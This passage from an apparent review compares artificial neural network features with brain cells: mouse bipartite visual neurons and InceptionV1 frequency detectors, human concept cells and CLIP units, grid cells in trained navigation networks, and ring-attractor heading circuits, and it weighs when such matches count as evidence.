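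They solved this with a closed loop between the animal and a digital twin, a network trained to predict the responses of the recorded neurons. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from the ImageNet dataset and used calcium imaging to record neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response, correcting for eye movements and for how active the mouse was. They then used these networks to design images for particular neurons. On the second day, they showed the same mice these images and recorded the same neurons. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses to new photographs was 0.71, after a correction for noise.

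For each neuron they first synthesized a single best image by feature visualization on the twin. They then made 20 variants, I₁ to I₂₀, by minimising

(1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to variant i, r_best is the predicted response to the best image, and d is the distance between two images in pixels. The first term penalises any variant predicted to produce less than 85% of the best response. The second term increases the distance between the two most similar variants, and λ sets the balance between the terms. If a neuron tolerates no change, its 20 variants will look nearly the same. For a simulated complex cell, the variants are stripes in different positions.

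Across 500 neurons in eight mice, responses to the variants averaged 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the 85% that the twin had predicted. The variants captured something more specific than closeness to the best image. Images even closer to it in pixels, but altered in random directions, produced only 55% as much response as the variants, and similar patches of real photographs produced 63% as much.

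Many neurons had variants with two distinct parts. In one part the pattern stayed fixed, and in the other it looked like different cut-outs from one larger texture. Ding and colleagues call these neurons bipartite. To test the description, they built new images from it:

image = m_V·T + m_F·B

B is the best image, T is a texture optimized for the neuron, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts. In each image, a random cut-out of T fills the variable part. The neurons responded 86% as strongly to these images as to the original variants. When cut-outs of a texture filled the whole area, the response fell to 31%, so most of these neurons were not simply responding to a texture wherever it appeared.

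The link to high-low frequency detectors comes from the spatial frequencies of the two parts. Among 1,200 randomly selected neurons, 76.5% preferred a higher frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part.

### Could the mouse result be an artifact?

The digital twin is a convolutional network, like InceptionV1, and researchers made the images for both with similar procedures that combine feature visualization with a reward for variety. If that technique tends to produce images with two contrasting halves, it could create a match between almost any two systems.

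Showing the images to living neurons is the best protection against this, because an error in the twin cannot make a mouse's neuron respond to an image. Ding and colleagues also trained the twin on neural responses rather than image labels, so its features were not simply those of an image classifier. They got similar variants when they changed the network architecture, the starting images or the method of synthesis.

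They also ran simulated simple and complex cells through the same procedure to check whether the method itself produced the two-part structure. The simulated cells did not show it. The simple cells scored low on an index of how much of the area tolerates shifts (median 0.53), the complex cells scored high (0.87), and the mouse neurons fell in between (0.65). The simulated cells also showed almost no difference in frequency between the two parts.

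Intermediate scores might come from a blend of the two classic cell types, so the researchers tested a model in which a fixed and a variable pattern overlap across the whole area. This model fitted worse than the model with separate parts, as did a model in which both parts tolerate shifts.

Calcium imaging can distort how selective a neuron appears, and two neighbouring cells mistaken for one might look like a single cell with two parts. Electrode recordings gave similar results, which did not depend on how contaminated a cell's signal was with spikes from other cells. The electrode sample was small, with 364 neurons from the relevant layers, and the better of the two models fitted to it reused a core trained on the imaging data. That reuse makes the check less independent, but it still addresses the main worry about imaging.

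A remaining concern is that the synthesized images are unlike anything a mouse normally sees. Of 41 million patches cut from photographs, only 0.006% were predicted to evoke a response as strong as the variants'. But those patches closely resembled the variants, which suggests that the same preference operates on natural images.

### How close is the match?

In their discussion, Ding and colleagues write that the mouse property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, but they did not measure the similarity. Both findings clearly fit the loose description "prefers finer texture on one side than on the other". But the detectors in InceptionV1 are a specialised family that makes up about 6% of one layer, whereas about three quarters of the sampled mouse neurons show the frequency difference. "High frequency" also means something different for a mouse. In the researchers' simulated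 tests, one cycle of a high-frequency pattern covered roughly 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, whereas a thumb at arm's length covers about two. The match concerns the relative frequencies of the two sides.

Researchers could measure the resemblance by running the mouse procedure on InceptionV1. They would make 20 variants for each of the 15 units, fit the two-part model and compare the results with those for other units in the layer. They could also show mice the drawn patterns from the network study and plot the same tuning curves. If the 15 units resembled mouse neurons no more than the other units did, the similarity between the two studies' descriptions would be a coincidence.

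The network feature was described by 2021, before the mouse result, so nobody could have adjusted its description to fit the mouse. But Ding and colleagues ran an open-ended search and then picked a counterpart from a large catalogue of known network features, which makes a chance match more likely than if they had made a prediction in advance. Repeating the study in another species, with the frequency difference specified beforehand, would remove this doubt. The researchers name primates as an important comparison, but similar work with digital twins in the primary visual cortex of macaques has mostly found oriented edges and stripes, so success there is far from certain.

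The mouse neurons tolerate shifts of the pattern in one part but not in the other, a property that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not describe. The network builds both sides of its detectors from groups of units that respond to a general range of frequencies, so both sides might tolerate shifts. In the mouse, the model with two shift-tolerant parts did worse. Researchers could quickly test the network by moving the texture on each side separately. If only the high-frequency side tolerated shifts, the match would be much more specific and much harder to attribute to luck. If both sides did, the two systems would share a preference for frequency contrast but compute it differently.

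Photographs could also explain part of the agreement. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, and the digital twin learned the mouse neurons' responses to ImageNet photographs. Cameras often blur the background, which puts fine texture next to coarse at the edge of an object. The photographs could not have created the mouse's preference, since its visual system did not develop by looking at them, but they may have made this preference easier to find than others. The concern is more serious for the network, which may have learned the feature because of blurred backgrounds. Training a network on images that are sharp throughout would settle this, and the equivalent in mice would be to repeat the whole loop with such images. Ding and colleagues did get similar results in three more mice with a twin first trained on films, but they still used the ImageNet photographs to extract the neurons' preferences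 from it.

All the evidence that the mouse neurons help to find boundaries comes from the digital twin. In one test, the researchers took photographs of birds outlined by hand and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. For 99.1% of the neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary, but three of the four kinds of image in the set combined two different patterns, so a random choice would also favour boundaries. The split between kinds is more informative. In the best image, the two patterns differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The variable part lined up with the high-frequency region whether that was the bird or the background, much as the network's units respond to changes of frequency that are not object boundaries.

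A digital twin that predicts responses to photographs well may still mispredict responses to images of striped birds. Showing these images to mice would test the preference directly. To establish that the neurons are used for finding boundaries, researchers would also have to silence them and see whether the mouse gets worse at separating objects from backgrounds. Mice can separate the two using texture cues, so the experiment is possible in principle.

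Comparing wiring could be a stricter test than comparing responses. Ding and colleagues also analysed a reconstruction of the connections between mouse neurons and found that neurons tend to tolerate more change than the neurons that send them signals. In the network, the groups that feed the detectors respond to a frequency at any orientation, while the detectors are tuned to one orientation. The two findings seem to show opposite trends, although they rely on different measures of tolerance, and the mouse connections lie within the upper cortical layers rather than between successive stages. As more of the reconstruction becomes available, researchers could check whether a bipartite neuron receives separate high- and low-frequency inputs on its two sides, which would be a much stronger match than anything found so far.

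### Concept cells and CLIP

The third resemblance is at the other end of visual processing. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded single neurons in eight epilepsy patients. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region important for memory, to find where the seizures began. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In the second, the patients saw three to eight new versions of each picture that had produced a response.

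Of 993 recorded units, each a single neuron or a small cluster, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. To count, a unit had to separate those pictures from the rest better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets, so chance should account for only a few of the 51. Eight units responded both to a person or object and to the written name.

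The neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry and to her name also responded to a drawing of her and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other women dressed as Catwoman. Another recording site responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. This suggests that the response depended on what the patient believed the picture showed, not just on what was in it.

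Such neurons became known as concept cells, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each concept has its own cell. Some of their units responded to two people, and they pointed out that they would have been very unlikely to find a cell's preferred person in a half-hour session if the cell responded to only one thing.

More recent recordings confirm the basic finding. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,415 units in 17 patients, of which 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name. Those in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active when patients recalled the person or object from a story, before any picture appeared. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala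 that responds to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the word "banana".

Researchers still dispute what these cells respond to. A recent study proposed that some respond to visual similarity between faces rather than to the person's identity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that the study showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold, so many of the responses could be false positives. They also argue that the responses came too late to reflect visual processing. Quian Quiroga discovered the cells, so he is not a neutral judge, but visual similarity is a difficult way to explain responses to written names and to recall without a picture.

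*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that look very similar to human neurons that respond to a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". In InceptionV1, by contrast, a unit that detects people responds to photographs of faces but not to drawings or text. The researchers inspected 50 units from one of CLIP's last layers and judged 76% interpretable. They did not find an exact counterpart to the Jennifer Aniston neuron, but a unit for the television series *Friends* also responds to her.

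Experiments on CLIP give good evidence that it uses such units. OpenAI researchers describe a "finance" unit that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The researchers predicted this mistake from the unit's responses, without comparing CLIP to the brain.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of related units rather than a separate unit for each person. It can also recognise photographs of San Francisco, though the researchers could not find a unit for the city. OpenAI says the resemblance to human cells surprised the researchers. But they compared only a few of the thousands of units in each layer with particular human cells, and with so many units to choose from, some could resemble those cells by chance.

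The more serious problem, as with CLIP's unit for yellow, is that the network learned from captions people wrote. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes the abstract units as a natural result of training CLIP's image and text parts to agree. The text part tends to learn features for topics, and the image part has to develop visual counterparts.

Selectivity for individuals may not depend on captions. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports that some units in a deep network for faces respond to a single person and others to several, much as neurons in the human medial temporal lobe do. Captions most easily explain why a unit responds to both a person's face and their name. To test this explanation, one could train a network on the same photographs without the captions and look for units that respond to both. The test would be imperfect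 because posters, magazine covers and name tags put faces and names in the same picture.

The two kinds of unit also appear to have different functions. CLIP uses its units to match images with text, while concept cells seem to support memory. Concept cells are active during recall and during sleep after learning, and damage to the medial temporal lobe, where they are found, generally impairs people's memory but leaves them able to perceive images. Concept cells can also acquire a new association within a single experiment, as Arruda and Quian Quiroga note, whereas CLIP's weights stay fixed after training.

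## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Grid cells, which track an animal's position, have some of the most recognisable tuning in the brain. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires at many separate places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. In 2018, two groups reported similar patterns in artificial networks they had trained to track position. A lattice is much more specific than a contrast between fine and coarse texture, so the resemblance seemed unlikely to be chance. Later work traced most of it to a choice the engineers had made about the networks' output.

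### Grid cells, modules and path integration

Physiologists first described grid cells in rats in 2005 and have since found them in mice and bats. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires in one place or in several places that form no obvious pattern.

Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in their position on the floor. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of theories about these cells, note that a rodent has only a handful of modules. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. A single module leaves the animal's position ambiguous because the activity of all the module's cells repeats at the same distances.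 Several modules with different spacings can rule out most of the candidate positions.

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. A module suits this task because the same rule for updating its activity works everywhere in the room. If one of its cells is active and the rat steps north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies a step further north. If the cells fired at irregular places, the brain would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

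Theorists have hand-built continuous attractor networks that work this way. These contain ordinary grid cells and conjunctive cells, which fire only when the animal is at a point of the lattice and faces a particular direction. Each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and these excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in that direction. Physiologists have found conjunctive cells in the entorhinal cortex, and connections estimated from the timing of spikes fit the scheme. The models also imply that a module's possible activity patterns form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because moving far enough in either of two directions brings back the same pattern. Recordings from grid cells later confirmed this. One model, published before anyone had discovered grid cells, predicted that cells would fire on a lattice, although a square one.

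### The first trained networks

Hand-built models cannot tell us whether grid cells are a natural solution to path integration, because theorists chose the connections to produce them. Training seemed to offer a fairer test. In the usual set-up, a simulated animal wanders around a square box 2.2 metres wide. The network receives the starting position and then the animal's velocity v at each time step, and has to output the current position. Its units are recurrent, which means that their activity g at one step feeds into the next. In a common version,

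g(t) = max(0, W·g(t−1) + V·v(t))

and a further set of weights turns g(t) into the output. Training adjusts all the weights. The engineers have to decide how the output should express position. They can ask for two coordinates, or for the activity of several hundred simulated place cells, each centred on a different spot. This choice of target turned out to matter more than anything else.

Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei (2018) trained networks to output coordinates and reported, to their surprise, that grid-like patterns appeared. Andrea Banino and colleagues (2018) trained theirs to output the activity of place cells with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) response, and wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) then proposed a mathematical theory of how these patterns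 form, meant to cover both hand-built and trained networks.

A longer version of this work, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), also identified problems with both earlier reports. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square, unlike those in the brain. Banino and colleagues' network stopped working when the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been during training. Its activity usually froze, whereas real grid cells keep firing in a regular pattern. Sorscher and colleagues also found a more basic problem with this network's most grid-like units when they compared them with noise.

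### The grid score and why noise can pass it

To decide whether a unit is grid-like, researchers first average its activity at each position in the box, which gives a map. They then calculate a grid score in three steps:

1. Slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two correlate at each displacement. For a lattice, this produces a central peak with other peaks around it.
2. Cut out a ring that contains the nearest surrounding peaks but not the central one.
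3. Rotate the ring by 60° and by 90°, correlate each rotated version with the original, and subtract the second correlation from the first.

A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60° but not after 90°, so its grid score is high. The reverse is true of a square lattice, so its grid score is below zero.

Random noise can also score high if it is smooth. Assigning a random value to each position and then filtering out rapid changes produces a map of blobs of similar size at roughly similar distances. A small box has room for only a few blobs, and in some maps they happen to lie about 60° apart. Such a map can score high without a lattice that continues across the whole box, because the score measures only the symmetry of the nearest peaks. A network with thousands of units has many chances to produce such a map by luck, so a picture of its 25 highest-scoring units is weak evidence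 unless it is compared with the 25 highest-scoring noise maps. When Sorscher and colleagues made this comparison, Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher than filtered noise.

This is a method artifact in the strict sense. The units' activity did vary with position, but they were labelled "grid cells" only because of the measure used. Sorscher and colleagues' own networks passed the test. They had stopped units from having negative activity and given the simulated place cells an inhibitory surround, so that each was most active at its centre and least active in a ring around it. Many units then developed regular triangular firing lattices, which researchers usually call hexagonal because each firing place has six neighbours.

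### A sweep of 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks that learn to path integrate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm and target. A network passed the navigation test if its error was below 10 cm. It passed the grid test if even one unit scored above a threshold, set at 0.8 in the main comparison. They concentrated the search around settings that had already produced grids, so the sweep was biased towards finding them.

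Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. Lattices appeared only when the target was a set of place cells with an inhibitory surround of a very specific shape. They did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, a distance and an angle, or a set of Gaussian place cells.

In their published work, Sorscher and colleagues described each place cell as a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider bump of the same height. Their code instead calculated a difference of softmaxes, which divides each bump by its total over all place cells before subtracting and so makes the wider bump lower. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on bumps of equal height, as described, no grids formed. They then searched densely among the differences of Gaussians that should work in theory. One of 1,086 runs produced grids as good as those from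 the softmax version. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did not.

### Why the target favours a single spacing

The theory developed by Sorscher and colleagues explains most of this pattern, and it shows where the lattice comes from.

The network's output is a weighted sum of its units' maps, so a map is useful if scaled copies of it can reproduce much of the target. Let P be a table of the target, with a row for each position and a column for each place cell, and let g be one unit's map, scaled to length 1. The best map minimises

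‖P − g·gᵀP‖²

which is the same as maximising gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ. Each entry of Σ measures how similar the target activity is at two positions. If identical place cells cover the box evenly, the similarity depends only on how far apart the positions are and in which direction. The best maps are then waves, that is, parallel stripes of high and low activity. How much a wave contributes depends on how strongly its spatial frequency is present in a place cell's response.

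For a narrow bump of width σ_E minus a wide bump of width σ_I, the strength at frequency k is proportional to

[A·exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − B·exp(−σ_I²k²/2)]²

where A and B are the volumes under the two bumps. Three cases explain what the sweep found:

- A Gaussian place cell has no second bump, so B = 0. The strength is greatest at k = 0, which means a flat map with no pattern.
- If the bumps have equal volume, as they roughly do in the softmax version, they cancel at k = 0. Both terms also vanish at high frequencies, so the strength peaks in between, at k² = 2·ln(σ_I²/σ_E²)/(σ_I² − σ_E²).
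- If the bumps have equal height and the second is twice as wide, its volume is four times as large. The terms then no longer cancel at k = 0, and a flat map wins again.

With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the equal-volume formula gives a wave that repeats about every 78 cm. A triangular lattice built from such waves has a spacing of about 90 cm. Doubling both widths would double the spacing.

The formula fixes the frequency of the wave but not its direction. Waves in every direction are equally good, and so are mixtures of them, most of which look irregular. Forbidding negative activity favors triangular lattices. Adding two waves at right angles gives a square pattern that ranges from −2 to +2. Adding three waves at 60° gives a triangular lattice that ranges from −1.5 to +3, so it loses less when negative values are not allowed. Square lattices arise when the target is so broad that only a few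 long waves fit into the box, mainly ones that run parallel to the walls, which accounts for Cueva and Wei's result.

This argument doesn't involve velocity. Sorscher and colleagues found the same lattices in a network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration. The target already contains the spacing, and any network that has to reproduce the target efficiently, without negative activity, tends towards the lattice.

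In the sweep, grid spacing increased as Schaeffer and colleagues widened the simulated place cells, which confirmed that the engineers' choice of width set the spacing. Each network developed only one module because its training target favoured one frequency. Rats have several modules, and no engineer sets their spacing. Real place cells also lack the inhibitory surround, vary in width and often fire in more than one place. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several firing places and a range of widths, the networks tracked position just as accurately but no longer developed grid cells.

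### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the sweep's results fitted their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to appear when it predicts they should not.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that this conceded the main point. They had objected that researchers picked an improbable target because it produced grids and then credited path integration. The need for careful tuning, which is common in machine learning, was not their complaint. A short summary on the first page of the 2023 article by Sorscher and colleagues does name the inhibitory surround as essential, but the article's highlights mention only path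 integration and nonnegative firing.

The two groups also disagreed about how well the theory predicts what networks do in practice. The reply came with new code that produced square lattices from Gaussian place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network, which randomly silenced half the units in one layer during training. When they reduced the silencing, the lattices disappeared but the network navigated as well as before. The reply reported that grids were robust to changes in the width of the place cells, but it tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm. Between 8 and 20 cm, grids appeared at some widths but not others, even in networks as large as those in the reply. Banning negative activity also raised the scores for both square and hexagonal lattices, which the theory does not predict. The theory seems to describe a necessary but not sufficient condition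 for networks to form grids.

Both sides of the dispute over robustness accept that the shape of the target decides whether grids appear, and that matters more for the argument from convergence than the dispute itself. Dorrell and Whittington similarly don't think a narrow range of working settings rules out the theory, since the brain could happen to use those settings. They think the more serious problem is that the theory needs place cells unlike those physiologists observe.

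This is a clear case of designers' choices acting as a shared cause. If researchers can adjust the target until grids appear, they will probably find a match with the brain's grid cells whether or not the demands of path integration explain those cells, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. One of the reviewers of Dorrell and Whittington's article made the related point that a model cannot easily support a claim about what grid cells are for if its builders also tuned it to produce them. The match is not evidence against the presence of the lattices in Sorscher and colleagues' networks, which are far more regular than noise, but it does not support the claim that the lattices arose there independently.

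Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete concluded more broadly that different objectives can lead to the same activity patterns, so a match does not reveal which objective the brain optimizes. One objective can also have many solutions, so even a network with the right objective may not resemble the brain. They expect single cells in networks and brains to match only when a task allows very few solutions. This is compatible with the contravariance principle, the idea that hard tasks force solutions to converge. Path integration in a small box is evidently not hard enough, since thousands of networks learned it without developing grid cells.

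### Conditions that do yield grids

Path integration still seems to be part of the explanation. Without it, the theory's lattices point in two directions, 30° apart, which physiologists have not observed in real modules. When networks must also path integrate, the lattices line up. Dorrell and Whittington argue that this alignment indicates what grid cells are for. If the brain only needed to encode position accurately, giving all the cells in a module the same lattice would be wasteful, because if one cell responds the same way at two positions, so do all the others. A shared lattice makes sense if the brain has to update its position estimate by the same rule everywhere.

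A mathematical version of this requirement is

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)·g(x) for every position x

where g(x) is the activity of all the units at x, and the matrix W depends on the movement Δx but not on the position. Dorrell and Whittington combined it with limits on activity and with two measures of how well the code distinguishes positions. The linear measure keeps rewarding the code for pushing apart the activity at two positions, even if they are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear one stops rewarding it at that point, so the code improves where positions are still easy to confuse. When units were scarce, they found the following optimal codes:

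| Measure of the code | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one firing place | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular firing places | Several grid modules |

When there were more units than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells were best in all four cases. Grids therefore require path integration, an accurate code for position and biological constraints such as limited, nonnegative activity. None of these conditions specifies a lattice or a spacing the way the surround did. Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized the early networks, have reached a similar result. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the group's later network developed several aligned modules without any simulated place cells as a target.

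This is better evidence that grid cells are a natural solution than the reports of 2018 and 2019 were. It still depends on what biologists already knew, since all these researchers were looking for conditions that produce grids and could discard the ones that failed. New predictions would be more convincing. Dorrell and Whittington report one partial success. Their theory implies small differences in angle between successive modules, and measurements in animals agree. However, they are reviewing a line of research that includes their own. One of the reviewers also suggested that if path integration and efficient coding yield only one module, the others might need a different explanation.

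### Removing the grid units

A trained network might have real lattices without using them to path integrate. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) tested this by ablation in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*. They used the architecture and training target of Sorscher and colleagues to train a network of 4,096 units to navigate in three environments, which had the same box but different random positions for the simulated place cells.

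The researchers sorted the units into 18 clusters by the symmetry of their maps. Three clusters contained band-like units, whose maps consist of parallel stripes, and the stripes in the three clusters ran at about 60° to one another. The combined activity patterns of these 604 units formed a torus in all three environments. The researchers checked this by counting the holes in the cloud of activity patterns, since a torus has two independent loops and encloses one cavity.

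In the brain, the torus appears in the activity of grid cells. In this network, only 56 of the 604 band-like units were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores. Two unrelated groups of that size, drawn from all 4,096 units, would share about 89 units on average (604 × 604/4,096). The researchers put the probability of so small an overlap arising by chance at around one in 10,000. The gap may be wider, because they had excluded 965 silent or poorly tuned units before sorting, and chance would predict an overlap of about 117 among the remaining 3,131.

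They then removed units in steps of ten by setting all their incoming weights to zero, and measured the error in position after 20 time steps. Removing units with high grid scores increased this error about as much as removing random ones, while removing band-like units increased it much more. Removing 50 band-like units left the torus in place but made one of its holes less distinct. After 200 were removed, the torus broke down and the network could hardly path integrate, whereas removing 200 random units left the torus intact.

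In path integration, mistakes add up, so damage to the mechanism should make the error grow with every step. When Schøyen and colleagues removed grid-like units, the error stayed almost flat over time. They suggest that these units help translate the network's position estimate into place-cell activity, which fits the theory that the training target produces the lattice. Dorrell and Whittington describe a similar explanation by Chu and colleagues (2025), in which the network splits movement across the floor into movements along two directions. For each direction, a set of band-like units tracks the distance travelled with a ring attractor, a circuit best known for tracking which way an animal is facing. The network then combines the bands into lattices because lattices help it match the target.

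The ablation has limits. Grid units may be redundant, so the remaining ones could compensate for those removed. A high grid score does not guarantee a lattice, so some of the top 604 units may not have been grid units. Two small clusters of units that respond near the walls also affected navigation, but the researchers did not investigate them further. In 2023, Sorscher and colleagues found a clearer torus among units with high grid scores than in the whole network, whereas Schøyen and colleagues' high-scoring units formed no simple shape. Training in three environments instead of one might explain the difference.

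Sorscher and colleagues also make the best case that the trained networks do work like the hand-built ones. They arranged the units of a trained network on a flat sheet, placing units with similarly positioned lattices close together. Any one unit's outgoing connections showed very little order, but on average units excited their neighbours and inhibited those further away, as in a continuous attractor network. A network could share this similarity with the brain and still differ from it in what the ablation tests, because the similarity concerns how the network holds a position while the animal stands still, not which units change the estimate when the animal moves.

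Animal experiments point to a different mechanism from the one in Schøyen and colleagues' network. In mice, removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region around the hippocampus disrupted grid cells, spared other cells that respond to position, and made the animals worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington originally called the behavioural evidence "specific and strong", but agreed that this was an overstatement after reviewers objected that experimenters can rarely isolate path integration in rodents. If the finding holds, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration in mice, but removing high-scoring grid units from the network has no special effect. The ablation results would have to match to show that the two systems use the feature in the same way.

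Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to update position by fundamentally different mechanisms, even though both contain cells with the same lattice. Comparing activity maps would never have revealed this, because different computations can produce the same tuning. Researchers can also compare wiring. No trained network has yet reproduced the brain's use of conjunctive cells to shift activity from one grid cell to the next. A network that did so, and that could no longer navigate when researchers removed those cells, would resemble the brain in how it navigates as well as in where its units fire.

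## Comparing mechanisms and not only responses

The trained navigation networks probably update position differently from rats, even though their lattices match. To compare mechanisms, researchers can examine the connections between cells, follow how activity changes from moment to moment, or disable corresponding parts of both systems and see whether the same abilities suffer.

When researchers compare mechanisms and not only responses, more details have to agree, so a match is less likely to be luck. But it is more likely to be a result of design, because researchers who want to compare mechanisms often copy some of the biology into the network first. An agreement is built in if engineers put the matching property into the network, fitted if they adjusted the network until it reproduced the recordings, and predicted if the network shows the property without either. A built-in match would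 occur whether or not the proposed mechanism is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A prediction is weaker evidence if biologists already know the answer, because researchers can try many settings and keep those that give it, as some did with grid cells.

### Heading direction

Rats, flies and many other animals have cells that fire when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. The leading explanation of how these cells keep track of turns is the ring attractor. A simple ring attractor has eight of these cells arranged in a circle, one for every 45° of heading. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits the cells on the far side.

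1. When the cell for 90° starts firing, it and its neighbours keep one another active and silence the rest. The activity settles into a single bump centred on 90°.
2. The connections are the same all the way round, so the bump is equally stable at any heading. Without further input it stays where it is, and the circuit remembers the heading.
3. Two more sets of cells, the shifters, receive a copy of the bump. One set fires more during clockwise turns and the other during counterclockwise turns. Each clockwise shifter excites the compass cell one step clockwise of its own heading.
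4. During a clockwise turn, the compass cells just ahead of the bump therefore receive extra excitation, and the bump moves clockwise. When the turn ends, the two sets of shifters cancel out and the bump stops.

Theorists proposed circuits of this kind for rats in the mid-1990s, before anyone could check the wiring. Confirmation came from the fruit fly, which has compass neurons in a ring-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged these neurons in walking flies and saw a single bump of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one vanished, as expected if the neurons inhibit one another. Neurons in a neighbouring structure, the protocerebral bridge, act as the shifters. Those on its left and right sides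 respond to turns in opposite directions, and their connections to the compass neurons are offset in opposite directions around the ring.

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, asked whether training alone would produce this circuit. Their network began with 100 randomly connected recurrent units. It received the starting heading and then the turning speed at each step, and had to output the sine and cosine of the current heading. Training also penalised high activity. Twelve units were silent after training, and the other 88 included compass units, which responded to heading but hardly to turning speed, and two groups of shifter units, which responded to heading and were more active during turns in one direction.

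The connections also resembled those of a ring attractor. Compass units excited units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Clockwise shifters excited compass units slightly clockwise of themselves and inhibited those on the other side. To test what each group did, the researchers cut its outgoing connections while the network ran. The bump dissolved without the compass units' output and formed again when the researchers restored it. Cutting off the clockwise shifters made a stationary bump drift counterclockwise, which suggests that the two sets of shifters normally counteract each other even at rest. It also impaired clockwise turns and made the bump move too fast during counterclockwise ones. When the researchers cut off both sets, the bump stayed still.

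An advantage of comparing heading-direction systems is that researchers have intervened on both the fly and the network. In 2017, Jonathan Green and colleagues inhibited shifter neurons in the fly's protocerebral bridge, and the fly's compass became worse at tracking turns. The match is still loose, and Cueva and colleagues describe their comparisons of tuning and connectivity as largely qualitative. Each shifter in the fly connects to one compass neuron, whereas each shifter in the network influences many. The network's shifters also inhibit the compass units behind the bump, a connection that nobody had observed in flies at the time.

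The training target explains part of the agreement. The network is trained to output the sine and cosine of the heading, which trace a circle as the heading changes. It computes both as weighted sums of its units' activity, so that activity has to contain a loop of some kind. But the target does not specify separate compass and shifter units, or connections offset in the direction of the turn. The network predicted those, although biologists already knew about the fly's circuit. Networks trained on slow turns developed a higher proportion of compass units, and those trained on fast turns developed a higher proportion of shifters. If animals that turn quickly also have more shifters than animals that turn slowly, the network will have predicted something nobody could have tuned it to produce.

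### Interneurons in the salamander retina

In the heading study, the researchers trained a network on a task and then compared it with an animal. With a digital twin, researchers can instead train a network to reproduce the output of a neural circuit and test whether its internal units resemble the cells inside that circuit.

The retina is a good place to compare mechanisms because biologists know its layout. Light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which drive ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way. Some cells, called ON cells, respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells respond when it gets darker. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, recorded 26 ganglion cells in three salamander retinas while showing them about 50 minutes of jittering photographs.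 For each retina, they trained a network to predict how its ganglion cells fired. The networks had three layers, with eight types of unit in each of the first two. The predictions were almost as accurate as the cells' own variability allowed.

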